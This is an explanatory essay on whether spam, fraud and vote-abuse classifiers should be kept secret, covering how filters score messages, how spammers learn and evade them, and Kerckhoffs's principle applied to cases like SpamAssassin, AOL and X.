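# Secret spam and fraud classifiers: what hiding the model protects, and how adversaries learn and evade it

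## How a filter decides and what can be hidden

Email providers, payment companies and benefit agencies use classifiers, or filters, to decide what to let through and what to stop or examine. A classifier is a program that labels a message, web page or transaction as malicious or legitimate. A learning algorithm usually derives its rules from past examples that people have labelled. Operators usually keep these rules secret because a spammer or fraudster who knew them could work around them. Critics reply that determined adversaries learn the rules anyway, and that secrecy leaves flaws unrepaired and gives honest people no way to contest a mistake.

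A filter can be secret in several ways. An operator can reveal what the filter looks at but hide the numbers it uses, or hide the whole model but still release its scores. These choices leave an attacker in very different positions. The differences are easiest to see in a filter small enough to compute by hand.

### From words to a score

The simplest useful filter is linear. It measures features of a message, such as whether a particular word appears, and each feature has a weight, the amount by which it raises or lowers the score:

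$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is the word's weight, and $b$ is a constant. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

Naive Bayes, a standard method in the spam filters of the early 2000s, gets its weights by counting. It treats words as independent of one another once one knows whether a message is spam. That is false ("free" and "offer" tend to travel together), but it means that the evidence from each word simply multiplies, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

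$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

The left side is the log odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall, and each later term compares how often a feature turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. A word eight times as common in spam adds log 8, or about 2.1. A word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight. (Absent words have terms too, but for rare words these are tiny, and the constant can absorb them.)

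In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. Each filter had just under 290,000 features, mostly words. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which here amounts to logistic regression. It also uses weights and a threshold, but its training picks the weights that best separate the labelled examples. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. Its strongest individual words also had more influence. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that adding words totalling −1 would get the median blocked spam through. The most negative single weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. Knowing the best word would therefore help a spammer more against the more accurate filter,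 where that word could supply nearly two thirds of the change needed.

Those filters are now obsolete. Many current ones are neural networks, which have no fixed weight for each word but still produce a score that is compared with a threshold someone sets. The added complexity doesn't necessarily hide how to evade a filter, as Biggio and Roli show in *Wild Patterns* with the example of malicious PDF detectors. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov found that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear detector, and guessed that the detector's mathematics hid the features that mattered. But their strategy was suited to linear models, and an attack designed for nonlinear ones later worked on detectors of the same kind.

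### A toy filter

An example filter has no constant and assigns weights to five words: pills +2.0, offer +1.0, free +0.5, meeting −0.8 and thanks −0.4. It blocks any message that scores above 2.4.

| Message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pills offer free | 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 | blocked |
| pills offer free meeting | 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.7 | blocked |
| pills offer free meeting thanks | 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 | passes |

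"Meeting" and "thanks" are good words, which lower a message's spam score. The spammer added them without removing anything, so the full advertisement still reaches its reader. The operator could catch this version by lowering the threshold to 2.2, but that would also block more legitimate mail.

Fraud models work in much the same way but use different features. *Fraud scores explained*, from the payment processor Stripe, describes a system that gathers signals about the payment, the customer and the device, gives more weight to strong warning signs such as a location mismatch, and returns one number that a business can use to approve, block or review the payment. Stripe blocks payments at its highest risk level by default. According to its *Risk setting and risk controls*, a merchant can also set a custom blocking threshold, so the model's builder doesn't necessarily decide which scores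 lead to a block.

Amsterdam piloted a model, Smart Check, to estimate whether a welfare application deserved investigation. In the Dutch government's public algorithm register, the city described it as trained on historical data with 15 data points. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate learned curve for each feature instead of the fixed weights a linear filter would use. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, a high score sent the application to investigators rather than rejecting it. The investigators could request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home.

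### What an operator can hide

At least seven things are open to concealment, and an operator can decide on each separately:

- the learning method, such as naive Bayes or a neural network
- the features, for instance the fact that the toy filter looks for "meeting" at all
- the training data, meaning the labelled examples behind the weights
- the weights
- the threshold
- the score of a particular message or payment
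- the reason for a particular decision

Researchers mostly think a filter shouldn't rely on keeping its learning algorithm secret. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, follow standard security practice and assume that everyone knows the algorithm. They note that some systems try to hide the features instead, and think this may be realistic where only a few copies of the system exist. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, reported that the security industry often mixed known features with undisclosed ones. For example, a malware detector might openly examine which system calls a program makes and also use a private reputation score.

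Suciu and colleagues also distinguish between knowing about a feature and having the ability to change it, and they call that ability leverage. Leverage affects how much harm a leak does. A spammer can easily add "thanks" to a message, but a fraudster who learns that a payment model uses account age cannot make a new account old. An attacker can also sometimes change a feature without knowing that the filter measures it.

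Knowing some of the seven secrets can also reveal others. Naive Bayes weights are ratios of counts, so, as Lowd and Meek point out, anyone with the exact training data and configuration could recompute them. Training data is hard to keep wholly private in this field because everybody with an inbox has a sample of similar data, so Barreno and colleagues found it unclear how much an operator gains by trying.

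A filter can give a reason for a decision without revealing much about its model. In Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the sample record of a blocked charge gives a risk score of 92, a risk level of "highest", and a message to the seller that Stripe blocked the charge as too risky, but it names none of the features behind the decision. A reason that named one, such as "billing address far from the device", would help an honest customer much more, but it would also help a fraudster.

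### What an attacker can see

The attacker cares about how much of this they can see in practice. The table shows what they could learn about the toy filter by starting from "pills offer free" and adding "meeting".

| Access | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Published model | all five weights and the threshold, without sending anything |
| Model on the user's own machine (a client-side classifier) | the same, after the work of taking the program apart |
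| Remote filter that returns scores | 3.5, then 2.7, so "meeting" has a weight of −0.8 |
| Remote filter that returns verdicts | "blocked" both times |
| No feedback | nothing |

Scores reveal much more to an attacker than verdicts do. With verdicts alone, "meeting" looks useless, although it moves the score most of the way to the threshold. With scores, a single subtraction gives the word's weight. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used scores to extract models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial machine-learning services. A logistic regression returns a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$. Inverting this formula gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, so an attacker can recover a model with $d$ features from $d+1$ queries, where a query is an input submitted to see how the classifier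 treats it. The toy filter would take six. When the services returned only labels, extraction still worked for several types of model but needed up to 100 times as many queries. The simplest version of the attack may not carry over to email, because it relies on the attacker setting each feature directly, whereas a spammer sends text and may not know which features the filter takes from it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) publishes the current official vocabulary. It calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker can submit queries but knows little or nothing else about it, with gray-box cases in between. It divides black-box evasion into score-based and decision-based attacks, which are the third and fourth rows of the table.

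In a common gray-box case, the attacker knows the features and the general method but not the weights. Biggio and Roli describe how such an attacker collects similar data, labels it (using the target filter's own answers, if these are available), and trains a substitute model to imitate the hidden one. Attacks that beat the substitute often beat the target too, though how often depends on what else the attacker doesn't know. Suciu and colleagues found that an existing evasion attack of this kind did worse when they limited the attacker's knowledge in several respects rather than only the usual one.

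Even an attacker in the bottom row knows something about the filter. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because, they argue, an attacker always knows what the classifier is for, and so knows roughly what sort of data trained it and what sort of changes might affect its decisions. A spammer who gets no feedback can still guess that office vocabulary looks legitimate. Lowd and Meek call evasion based on such guesses a passive attack. In what they call an active attack, the spammer sends queries to the target filter and learns from the results, which requires a way to see which messages get through, such as an account with the same mail provider.

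Different people also have different access to the same model. A merchant using Stripe may see the score of 92, while the cardholder usually learns only that the payment failed (the fourth row). A welfare applicant is in an even worse position, because a letter from an investigator need not reveal whether a model prompted it.

### Evasion and poisoning

All the attacks so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier passes it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. Suppose spammers got enough pill advertisements labeled "legitimate" into the training data that the next retraining lowered the weight of "pills" from +2.0 to +0.8. The original message, "pills offer free", would then score 2.3 and pass without any good words. Every other advertisement containing "pills" would also score lower.

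Mail filters are open to poisoning because many of them learn from their users. Volunteers labeled the Hotmail messages, and Lowd and Meek acknowledge that some users mislabel messages maliciously. Barreno and colleagues call attacks that influence training "causative" and those that don't "exploratory", and older papers use the same terms. The argument over secrecy is mostly about evasion, but a poisoner who knows the features and has a good substitute model can also test in advance what a batch of false examples would do.

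### Kerckhoffs's principle and two claims about secrecy

Critics of hidden filters usually appeal to cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a changeable key. Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*, which lists six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm, and the third is that the correspondents can change the key at will. By "secrecy" he meant that of the tables, codebooks and machines, not of the key. He worried that an army, which has to issue these to many people, might lose a set in any engagement. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws the wider lesson that a security system should have few secrets and that these should be easy to replace.

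A filter doesn't fit this scheme well. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, argues that anything that has to stay secret is part of the key, which would make the weights, and perhaps the features, the key of a spam filter. But a cipher key is random, so its owner can replace it with another random key without weakening the cipher. A filter gives "pills" a weight of +2.0 because spammers sell pills, and an operator who changed that number just to confuse them would misclassify more mail. Schneier makes a related point about airline security, which has dozens of secrets that can't be reduced to a single key.

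People who cite the principle against hidden filters often conflate two claims. The weak claim is that security resting on secrecy fails once the attacker has learned the model. The strong claim is that concealing a system leaves it less secure than publishing it would. Kerckhoffs's second requirement supports only the weak claim. Schneier, a critic of secret algorithms, says explicitly that the principle "doesn't speak to actual publication". An operator can accept the weak claim, plan for a leak, and still decline to publish the filter. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, by one of the people who popularised the slogan against obscurity, takes a similar position, that secrecy adds to the attacker's work but nobody should depend on it as the main protection.

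The two claims also need different evidence. How much the weak claim matters depends on how hard it is to learn a filter and how soon that knowledge goes out of date. The strong claim compares the same filter hidden and published, and it is much harder to test. Publishing the toy filter would show every spammer that adding "meeting" and "thanks" helps a message get through. For the strong claim to hold, publication would have to help the operator more than this hurts. For example, outsiders might notice how easily the two words get spam through, and the filter might be fixed before spammers had used them much.

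## The case for keeping the model secret

The argument for hiding a spam or fraud filter is that it can detect bad intent only indirectly, through signs that tend to accompany it, such as a word, a burst of activity or an odd location. Abusers can often drop these signs and still do what they came to do. Once enough of them know which signs the filter uses, the signs no longer separate them from everyone else. Tax and welfare agencies use the same argument to defend secret fraud models.

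Stack Exchange, the question-and-answer network that includes Stack Overflow, has applied this reasoning to fraudulent voting. This is a good test case because the disputed secret is little more than a number.

### A warning at the limit

Stack Overflow users vote on one another's posts, and the votes build the author's reputation. *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2021) points out that reputation brings privileges on the site and is associated with greater trust from other users, so some people try to fake it. In serial voting, one person votes on many posts by the same author, sometimes through extra accounts called sockpuppets.

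Stack Overflow runs a daily script that looks for suspicious voting and cancels the votes. The site's 2009 post *More Voting Anomalies* announced that the script could now detect sockpuppets automatically and would nullify voting patterns too far outside the statistical norm. The post doesn't give the norm, and explains, "I don't want users optimizing around the various checks we do."

In June 2018 a user proposed a popup to warn anyone about to cast too many votes on one person's posts that the site might reverse them. The proposal ended up with a score of −14, and the replies in *popup before possible serial voting* explain why. One reply, whose writer didn't know the real rule, supposed a limit of ten votes on one user in a week. A cheat would vote until the popup appeared, stop, and wait a few days until it went away. The votes already cast would still be fraudulent, but the script would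 not reverse them.

Publishing a vote limit is different from publishing a speed limit. A driver who stays just below the speed limit is driving as the law intends, but a cheat who stops at nine votes stays within the vote limit while still casting dishonest votes, which the limit is meant to prevent. The site's operators count votes only because they can't observe honesty directly.

Another reply argued that if the warning were always accurate, people could use it to work out the rule without ever setting off the script, which leaves a record that moderators can look at. If the rule were ten votes a week, a cheat with the warning would find the limit in one sitting at no risk, and could then have forty accounts cast nine votes each, or 360 a week. Without the warning, the cheat could still try three votes, then four, and so on, and watch for the drop in reputation that follows a reversal.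 The cheat can learn the limit either way, but secrecy makes each trial slower and puts at least one failure on record. If the real rule combined several statistics, the results would also be harder to interpret.

An honest user who discovers a good author and upvotes everything they have written may lose those votes without warning. The second reply conceded that a softer reminder for new users might be acceptable. A comment under the proposal said that moderators tend to warn suspected cheats by hand and suspend only those who ignore the warning.

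In a CERIAS post, Eugene Spafford argues in general terms that secrecy adds to an attacker's work and can also make the defender more likely to notice an attack, because the attacker has to probe a hidden system and the defender can watch for probing. He goes further than most defenders of secrecy by arguing that most current systems already rely on obscurity and that it works, since a flaw nobody has found isn't yet doing harm.

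Spafford objects to owners who discover a flaw and then try to keep it secret forever, because determined opponents will find it. Systems therefore need several layers of protection that can tolerate a leak until someone repairs the flaw. This advice doesn't fit filters well, because Spafford was writing about software, where a vendor can usually issue a patch. The toy filter's weakness to "meeting" can't be patched in the same way, since any filter that gives credit for signs of legitimacy will have some such word. Retraining may only change which words work best. Spam filter operators are therefore often keeping a known kind of flaw secret indefinitely, which is very close to what Spafford warns against.

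### Why a filter has no key

The popup discussion prompted a computer science graduate to post another question on the network that month. The graduate had learned to assume that an opponent knows the system, and asked why spam detection at Stack Exchange seemed to depend on the opponent not knowing it. As far as the graduate could tell, Amazon, Steam and YouTube took the same approach.

According to the higher-scoring answer, obscurity is always worse than a design that satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, but sometimes no such design is available. One example is copy protection on DVDs. A customer's player needs the key to show the film, so the publisher has to give the key to the person it is trying to restrict. Spam detection has no way to use a secret key either, according to the answer, so obscurity is the only option.

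Miessler, in *Dead Drops and Security Through Obscurity*, defines the bad kind of obscurity as hiding a system's mechanism rather than its key. The computer scientist Ed Felten gave a reason to rely on secret keys instead of secret algorithms in a comment under Spafford's post. If someone picks a key at random, the defender can calculate an attacker's odds of guessing it. For a 128-bit key and $n$ different guesses, they are

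$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n}{2^{128}}$$

A billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-30}$. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a secret algorithm, so nobody can say whether the risk is acceptable.

A classifier's weights are more like Felten's secret algorithm than like a key. They come from patterns in mail that spammers also see, so a spammer who guesses that "meeting" looks more legitimate than "pills" is very likely to be right. The guess can also be rough, whereas a key with one wrong bit won't decrypt a message properly. A spammer who thinks the weight of "meeting" is −0.6 when it is really −0.8 will still benefit from adding the word.

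Even if an operator could replace leaked weights at random, as it can a key, it would still face a more basic obstacle. A key separates the people who hold it from those who don't, but email has to accept messages from strangers, and an honest stranger can't hold anything that a dishonest one couldn't also get. Cryptographic signatures can establish which domain sent a message, but a spammer can register a domain and sign mail from it. Online shops have the same problem with new customers, whose card details may be real but stolen.

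The "no key" premise mostly holds for filters that judge strangers, although some researchers have tried to build a random secret into detectors. Besides keeping the model secret, an operator can look for features that are hard to change even when everyone knows about them. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes several used by SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that publishes its rules. Some match patterns in how mail is delivered, and the developers consider these effectively impossible to evade. Others detect side effects of the spammers' own software that would be hard to remove. Secrecy helps most when a filter has too few such features. Detecting serial voting may be one such case, since a cheat can vote less often.

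### Raising the price of abuse

A comment on the copy-protection answer suggested judging spam filters more like copy protection than data security. A company guarding customer records wants to stop every attack because a single breach can be a disaster. A film studio expects someone to break its copy protection eventually, but it still makes money if the protection delays or reduces piracy. Similarly, a spam filter is effective even if it lets through one message in a hundred.

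arp (2018), in *"Security through obscurity" is bad for security systems*, the other answer to the question, adds the economics. Spam changes quickly, so a defence that works only for a while is worth having if it is cheap to set up. And because spammers profit from crude attacks as well as clever ones, a cheap defence that stops only the crude ones makes a valuable first layer.

A little algebra shows what this argument needs. Suppose a spammer sends $N$ messages a day and earns $v$ on average from each one delivered. Learning the filter costs $F$ and raises the share that gets through from $p_0$ to $p_1$, until the operator changes the filter after $T$ days. Learning it pays only if

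$$N\,v\,(p_1 - p_0)\,T > F$$

In an invented example, a spammer sends a million messages a day, earns a hundredth of a cent for each one delivered, and can raise the pass rate from 10% to 60% by learning how the filter works. That knowledge is worth $50 a day. If it costs $300 to acquire and the operator changes the filter every five days, the spammer gains only $250 and loses money overall. If the filter stays the same for a month, the gain is $1,500. On this view, an operator can deter spammers without making the filter impossible to learn, as long as the cost of learning it, $F$, stays high and the time between changes, $T$, stays short. Publishing the model would push $F$ close to zero.

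The weak point is that spammers don't each have to pay $F$. SpamAssassin's developers observe that most spammers no longer write their own software, so one person could learn the filter and sell the result. A hundred buyers splitting the $300 would pay $3 each. Shared software does delay evasion, though, because someone has to write and release the fix, and then spammers have to upgrade. The developers say that this can take several months, during which a rule works very well, and that many spammers keep using old versions for years. One public rule matched a phrase from a 1990s chain letter and was still catching spam long afterwards.

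This supports arp's claim that low-effort, temporary defences are worth having, but it is awkward for secrecy, because all those rules were public. Spammers too lazy to read a published rule will be caught whether or not the operator hides it, and a skilled gang may learn the rule even if it is hidden. Secrecy makes a difference for the spammers in between, who would use a published rule but wouldn't run experiments to discover a hidden one. The case for secrecy based on attackers' effort depends on there being many such spammers. Neither arp nor the SpamAssassin developers estimate how many there are, although the developers say that some of the more adept spammers, such as phishing gangs, keep track of their rules.

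Both accounts also predate chatbots, which make it easier to rewrite a message whenever it stops working. In July 2026 X, formerly Twitter, spent 24 hours posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes the updates as a look at how AI-generated spam evolves and how X counters it. If software can do the experimenting, $F$ falls for hidden filters too, and operators have to rely more on changing the filters quickly.

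arp thought the economic argument applied more to email and comment spam than to voting. That seems right, and it means that Stack Exchange's vote policy needs the argument about warnings more than the one about costs. A bulk spammer who meets resistance can move to an easier site, but someone who wants reputation on Stack Overflow has nowhere else to get it, and so has more reason to keep trying.

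Stack Exchange uses both secret and public defences against ordinary spam. In Stack Overflow's *How does spam protection work on Stack Exchange?*, a member of the volunteer group Charcoal writes that some layers are "deliberately secretive" and that the limit on how fast a visitor can send requests is unpublished. Other defences are public, including the rule that six spam flags from users delete a post. Charcoal also runs a bot, SmokeDetector, that scans new posts and can flag them automatically. On its ten busiest sites, 29,187 of its 29,403 flags were correct. These figures show how rarely the bot flagged legitimate posts, but not how much spam it missed, and the bot scans only posts that the earlier layers let through.

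### What platforms hold back when they publish code

Several companies have published most of their code but kept the anti-abuse parts secret. When Reddit released its code in 2008, it withheld only its anti-cheating and spam protection code, according to BetaNews' *Reddit opens everything plus the kitchen sink to the OSS community*. Reddit stopped publishing its main code in 2017, and the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit's Main Code Is No Longer Open Source* (2017) mentions the difficulty of developing new features "in the clear". The programmers' site dev.to planned to move its anti-spam code and some ranking algorithms into separate closed services before releasing the rest, because "we wouldn't want [them] to be gamed".

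When Twitter published its recommendation code in 2023, it left out anything that would compromise users' safety and privacy or "the ability to protect our platform from bad actors". It released the training code for four models that detect adult images, adult text, toxic posts and abuse, but held back several other models and rules "because of the adversarial nature of this area".

Operators' decisions to hide moderation code show what they believe, and they know their attackers better than outsiders do. But a company can have other reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding arguments about individual moderation decisions. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the missing safety classifiers a significant omission in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, because platforms increasingly use them to demote borderline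 posts without telling anyone. He didn't think the risk of gaming was in principle an argument against transparency, since a platform can detect gaming and make its algorithms more resistant to it. He acknowledged that this would be harder for Twitter after it had lost so many engineers.

In January 2026, X published a new version of its recommendation code but withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons", although Twitter had disclosed the equivalent numbers in 2023. Users immediately began posting advice on how to go viral. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell said that they couldn't possibly draw such conclusions from what X had released. His remark suggests that withholding weights can keep users from learning how to game the ranking, but his main complaint was that the release was no use to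 auditors either.

In July Elon Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase once its staff had checked it for vulnerabilities, and to invite outsiders to confirm that the running system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). On August 13 X released its working ranking weights and the code that filters posts (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). It also began testing a tool that shows people the labels limiting the reach of their posts. X said it wanted users to be able to judge "whether the system is fair" (quoted in Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026).

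Even then X kept some things back. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, reports that X left out some rule files and the prompts for one of its AI systems, and replaced several severity cutoffs with a dummy value. X now publishes much of what it looks for but still hides some of the cutoffs, the same kind of secret that Stack Exchange refused to reveal in a popup.

Outsiders no longer need much skill to use what X publishes. Peter Mick, who reads every release with the help of the chatbot Claude, posted a plain-language summary of the early December update within about a day. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick explained which replies X's spam labels now skip, but couldn't confirm that another new penalty was live because one switch was missing from the public code. Mick also found that X had changed one of its published ranking weights four times since August, so advice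 based on the exact numbers may be out of date within a few weeks.

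## The case against depending on secrecy

Apache SpamAssassin's developers publish their filter's rules, and people have often asked them whether secret rules would work better. In an answer from the mid-2000s, they accept that publishing a rule alerts some spammers, who then change their messages, but say that this is true "only to a degree". They give four reasons for publishing: many spammers don't keep track of the rules, some rules are hard to evade, outsiders improve published rules, and spammers work out secret rules anyway.

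These reasons support different conclusions. The weak claim is that nobody should depend on secrecy, which follows if spammers work out secret rules anyway. The strong claim is that hiding a filter makes it less secure, and only the improvements that outsiders make support it. Spammers' inattention and the difficulty of evading some rules show only that publishing does less harm than one might expect.

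### Who reads the rules

Anyone can install SpamAssassin, so a spammer can run a message through it and edit the text until it passes. The blogger Gruber (2003) had expected SpamAssassin to miss too much spam for this reason, but decided that spammers clever enough to do this were very rare. In one week, 13 spam messages got past his copy, and 8 of them scored within half a point of his cutoff. This is weak evidence because his cutoff was 3.5, below the program's default of 5, so it would have caught many messages edited to score just under the default.

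Apache SpamAssassin's developers debated secrecy on a wiki page called *Rules Project*. Loren Wilton, a contributor, wrote there that a rule usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within some 16 hours of someone posting its text on the users' mailing list. Within a week it was almost useless, though a few rules recovered months later. Yet the same rules could be downloaded publicly without any such loss, and discussing on the list how a rule worked did it no noticeable harm.

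Wilton found this strange and didn't explain it. Perhaps a few developers of spam software read the list but never searched the whole rule set for the rules that were catching their spam, and learned of them only from postings. If so, even an open project benefits when its public rules are a little hard to find. But Wilton gave no data, and jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows one public rule that stayed useful for much longer.

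Justin Mason, another developer, agreed that spammers reading the rules was a problem, but thought an open-source project had to live with it. He would keep information secret if a prosecutor needed it to convict a major spammer, because a conviction could do more good than any rule. He saw little point in secrecy that would improve filtering for a few months at a few sites. Even so, he declined to discuss some techniques openly, ending his list of reasons for openness with "There are other techniques, also, but let's not talk about them here".

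Publishing a rule is easier to defend if the rule is hard to evade. For example, some spam software sends mail through other people's home computers, and it always risks having them listed by Spamhaus, which maintains lists of such machines. A spammer who knows this still has to find other machines. The same argument doesn't justify publishing a rule about wording, because a spammer can get around it by typing a different word.

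### How spammers beat AOL's hidden filter

The developers' evidence that spammers work out secret rules comes from AOL, then a large internet and email provider. In the early 2000s, several anti-spam systems worked by sharing hashes, which are short strings computed from messages. When one user reported a message as spam, the system passed its hash to other users' filters, which could then block identical copies. In the simplest version, changing a single character produced a completely different hash, so the filter no longer recognised the message.

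After the release of Vipul's Razor, an open-source system of this kind, random text began to appear in spam. The random text made every copy of a message different, so reporting one copy did not help block the next. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that spammers were trying to defeat Razor and similar open systems such as DCC and Pyzor. That would have been a good argument for secrecy, since spammers could read the code of all three.

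Later the developers saw the documentation for a program that spammers used to send their mail. It explicitly described the random text as a way to evade a hash-sharing system inside AOL. AOL had kept that system secret, and the spammers had neither its source code nor any published description. Mason dates the development of these "hash busters" to 2002 and 2003, and writes that the project realised its mistake about a year afterwards.

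Nobody at SpamAssassin saw how the spammers learned to get past AOL's filter, but the developers suggest trial and error, possibly with test accounts at AOL and messages altered by hand. Even if AOL hid its code, its method of computing hashes and the number of reports that triggered a block, a spammer only had to notice that identical copies stopped arriving while varied ones got through. Once the spamming program's developer had added random text as a feature, customers could use it without running their own tests or knowing anything about AOL.

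The case is good evidence for the weak claim, but it doesn't show that AOL should have published its system. The open systems may have given the spammers the idea of what to look for. It is also unclear how long AOL's filter worked before the spammers beat it, and if secrecy delayed them by a year, it may well have been worth having. Their experiments on AOL's servers also gave AOL a chance to notice them, the advantage that the CERIAS post claims for hidden systems.

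Mason instead concluded from it that a small filter's rule can stop working even if the rule stays secret, because a bigger filter that relies on the same sign can force spammers to change. The spammers had changed their software because of AOL, and the open-source filters had to deal with the result. Mason added that other defenders may rediscover a secret anyway. SpamAssassin had been matching about five aspects of one spam program's behaviour before anyone connected them.

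### How far Kerckhoffs's argument carries over

Defenders of secret filters can reply that a temporary advantage is enough. Kerckhoffs faced the same reply in 1883 from some authorities, who argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher is good enough if the enemy needs that long to break it. They added that an army could change its key whenever it liked.

Kerckhoffs thought this was wrong for several reasons. Some messages matter for much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. Although an army must be able to change its key, he thought it was a mistake to count on doing so during the upheavals of a long campaign.

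The point about later messages applies well to filters. A spammer who discovers that "meeting" lowers the toy filter's score can use the word in millions of messages with no further effort. The discovery stays useful until the operator changes the filter, just as a broken key stays useful until the army changes it.

An enemy who breaks a cipher can read old messages they have stored, but a spammer who learns how a filter works today can't deliver the mail it blocked last month. A leak damages only the filter's future decisions, so temporary secrecy is worth more to a filter than to a cipher.

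Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that the key be replaceable. A mail provider that runs its filter on its own servers can replace it everywhere at once, whereas a nineteenth-century army had to reach officers scattered across a campaign. But this requirement still causes the most trouble for a filter, because new weights, unlike a new key, have to separate spam from legitimate mail.

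Kerckhoffs set his six requirements for a system that many commanders would use indefinitely, and he allowed that many ingenious schemes could serve a few people for a brief exchange. A filter that ships to millions of customers' computers resembles the codebooks he wanted the army to abandon much more than a fraud model in one bank's data centre does, because attackers can't capture a copy of a model that never leaves the bank.

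Even the bank can suffer a leak, for instance through an employee, and a retrained model will probably rely on many of the same signs of fraud. The best objection is that fraudsters also change their methods, so some of the leaked information will go out of date even if the bank does nothing.

### Whether hiding a filter makes it worse

Kerckhoffs's second requirement supports only the weak claim, but his essay also contains an early argument for the strong one. He describes an encrypted dispatch that reached the French war ministry while the man responsible for ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and he succeeded in a few hours. Kerckhoffs thought French generals trusted weak ciphers partly because nobody was doing serious work on breaking them. He wanted the army to adopt a method that military schools could teach openly, and he expected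 officers who had learned to break ciphers to make fewer mistakes when using them.

SpamAssassin's developers similarly argue that a rule that looks fantastic on one person's mail often has weaknesses that emerge once other people examine it and try it on theirs. Mason also hoped that openness would bring new people into the work. After he gave a talk on analysing spam at a hacker conference in San Diego, he found that quite a few people were already doing it quietly on their own, and that the project was missing out on what they knew.

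But publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that anybody will review it. Apache SpamAssassin's developers complained in *SpamAssassin Rules Project*, a planning document from the same period, that they had too few good rules and had largely failed to recruit people to write more. Some users wrote rules for themselves but wouldn't go through the elaborate process of submitting them. Most contributors worked in English, and the project was weaker at testing rules for other languages. A large provider can pay reviewers and test a secret rule on far more mail than these volunteers had. Wider testing is also best at finding rules that block legitimate mail, so it makes a filter more accurate but not necessarily harder to evade.

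Critics also argue that designers who count on secrecy neglect robustness. An operator who believes that no spammer will guess "meeting" has little reason to look for features that are harder to fake, and outsiders can't press the operator to fix a weakness they can't see. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) argues on economic grounds that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies that face no market test, tend to hide more than is good for society.

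The objection is that operators get feedback whether or not they publish. Users complain when spam reaches them, and a payment company loses money or customers when it misses fraud. An operator can also keep a filter secret while designing it to withstand a leak. This objection is stronger for spam than for welfare fraud, where successful fraud may never be discovered and nobody complains about a payment that looked normal.

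A third worry is that testing can mislead the operator. Suppose the operator of the toy filter tests it on 100 copies of "pills offer free", and it blocks them all. If the tester knows the weights and adds "meeting" and "thanks" to each copy, the filter blocks none. An operator who runs only the first test will believe the filter is much stronger than it is, and won't find out until a spammer gets past it by experimenting.

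The second test can mislead as well. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* points out that security researchers often require a system to withstand every attacker in a very broad class, although the engineers who run systems often know who their enemies are. If most spammers never discover the two words, the zero understates the filter's protection. The operator could also run both tests in private, so the example is a good reason to show the model to the testers but not to everyone.

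Operators can make a similar reply to all three points, because they can hire reviewers, design for a leak and test against informed attackers without publishing anything. Publication adds pressure on operators who wouldn't otherwise do these things, and it brings help from outsiders they would never have thought to hire. It may also have a benefit that doesn't depend on review. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses an economic model to identify conditions under which a firm gains from publishing its algorithm even though users respond strategically.

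### Swire's model

Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, contrasts the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships, and tries to say when each is right. Swire asks how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases.

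| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | public domain | open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | military | information sharing |

Publishing the toy filter would clearly help attackers by giving them two good words, so it belongs in the bottom row. Whether it is a military or an information-sharing case depends on how much the outside reviewers would contribute. When disclosure helps both sides a lot, the natural compromise is to tell other defenders but not the public, as banks do when they warn one another about a new fraud.

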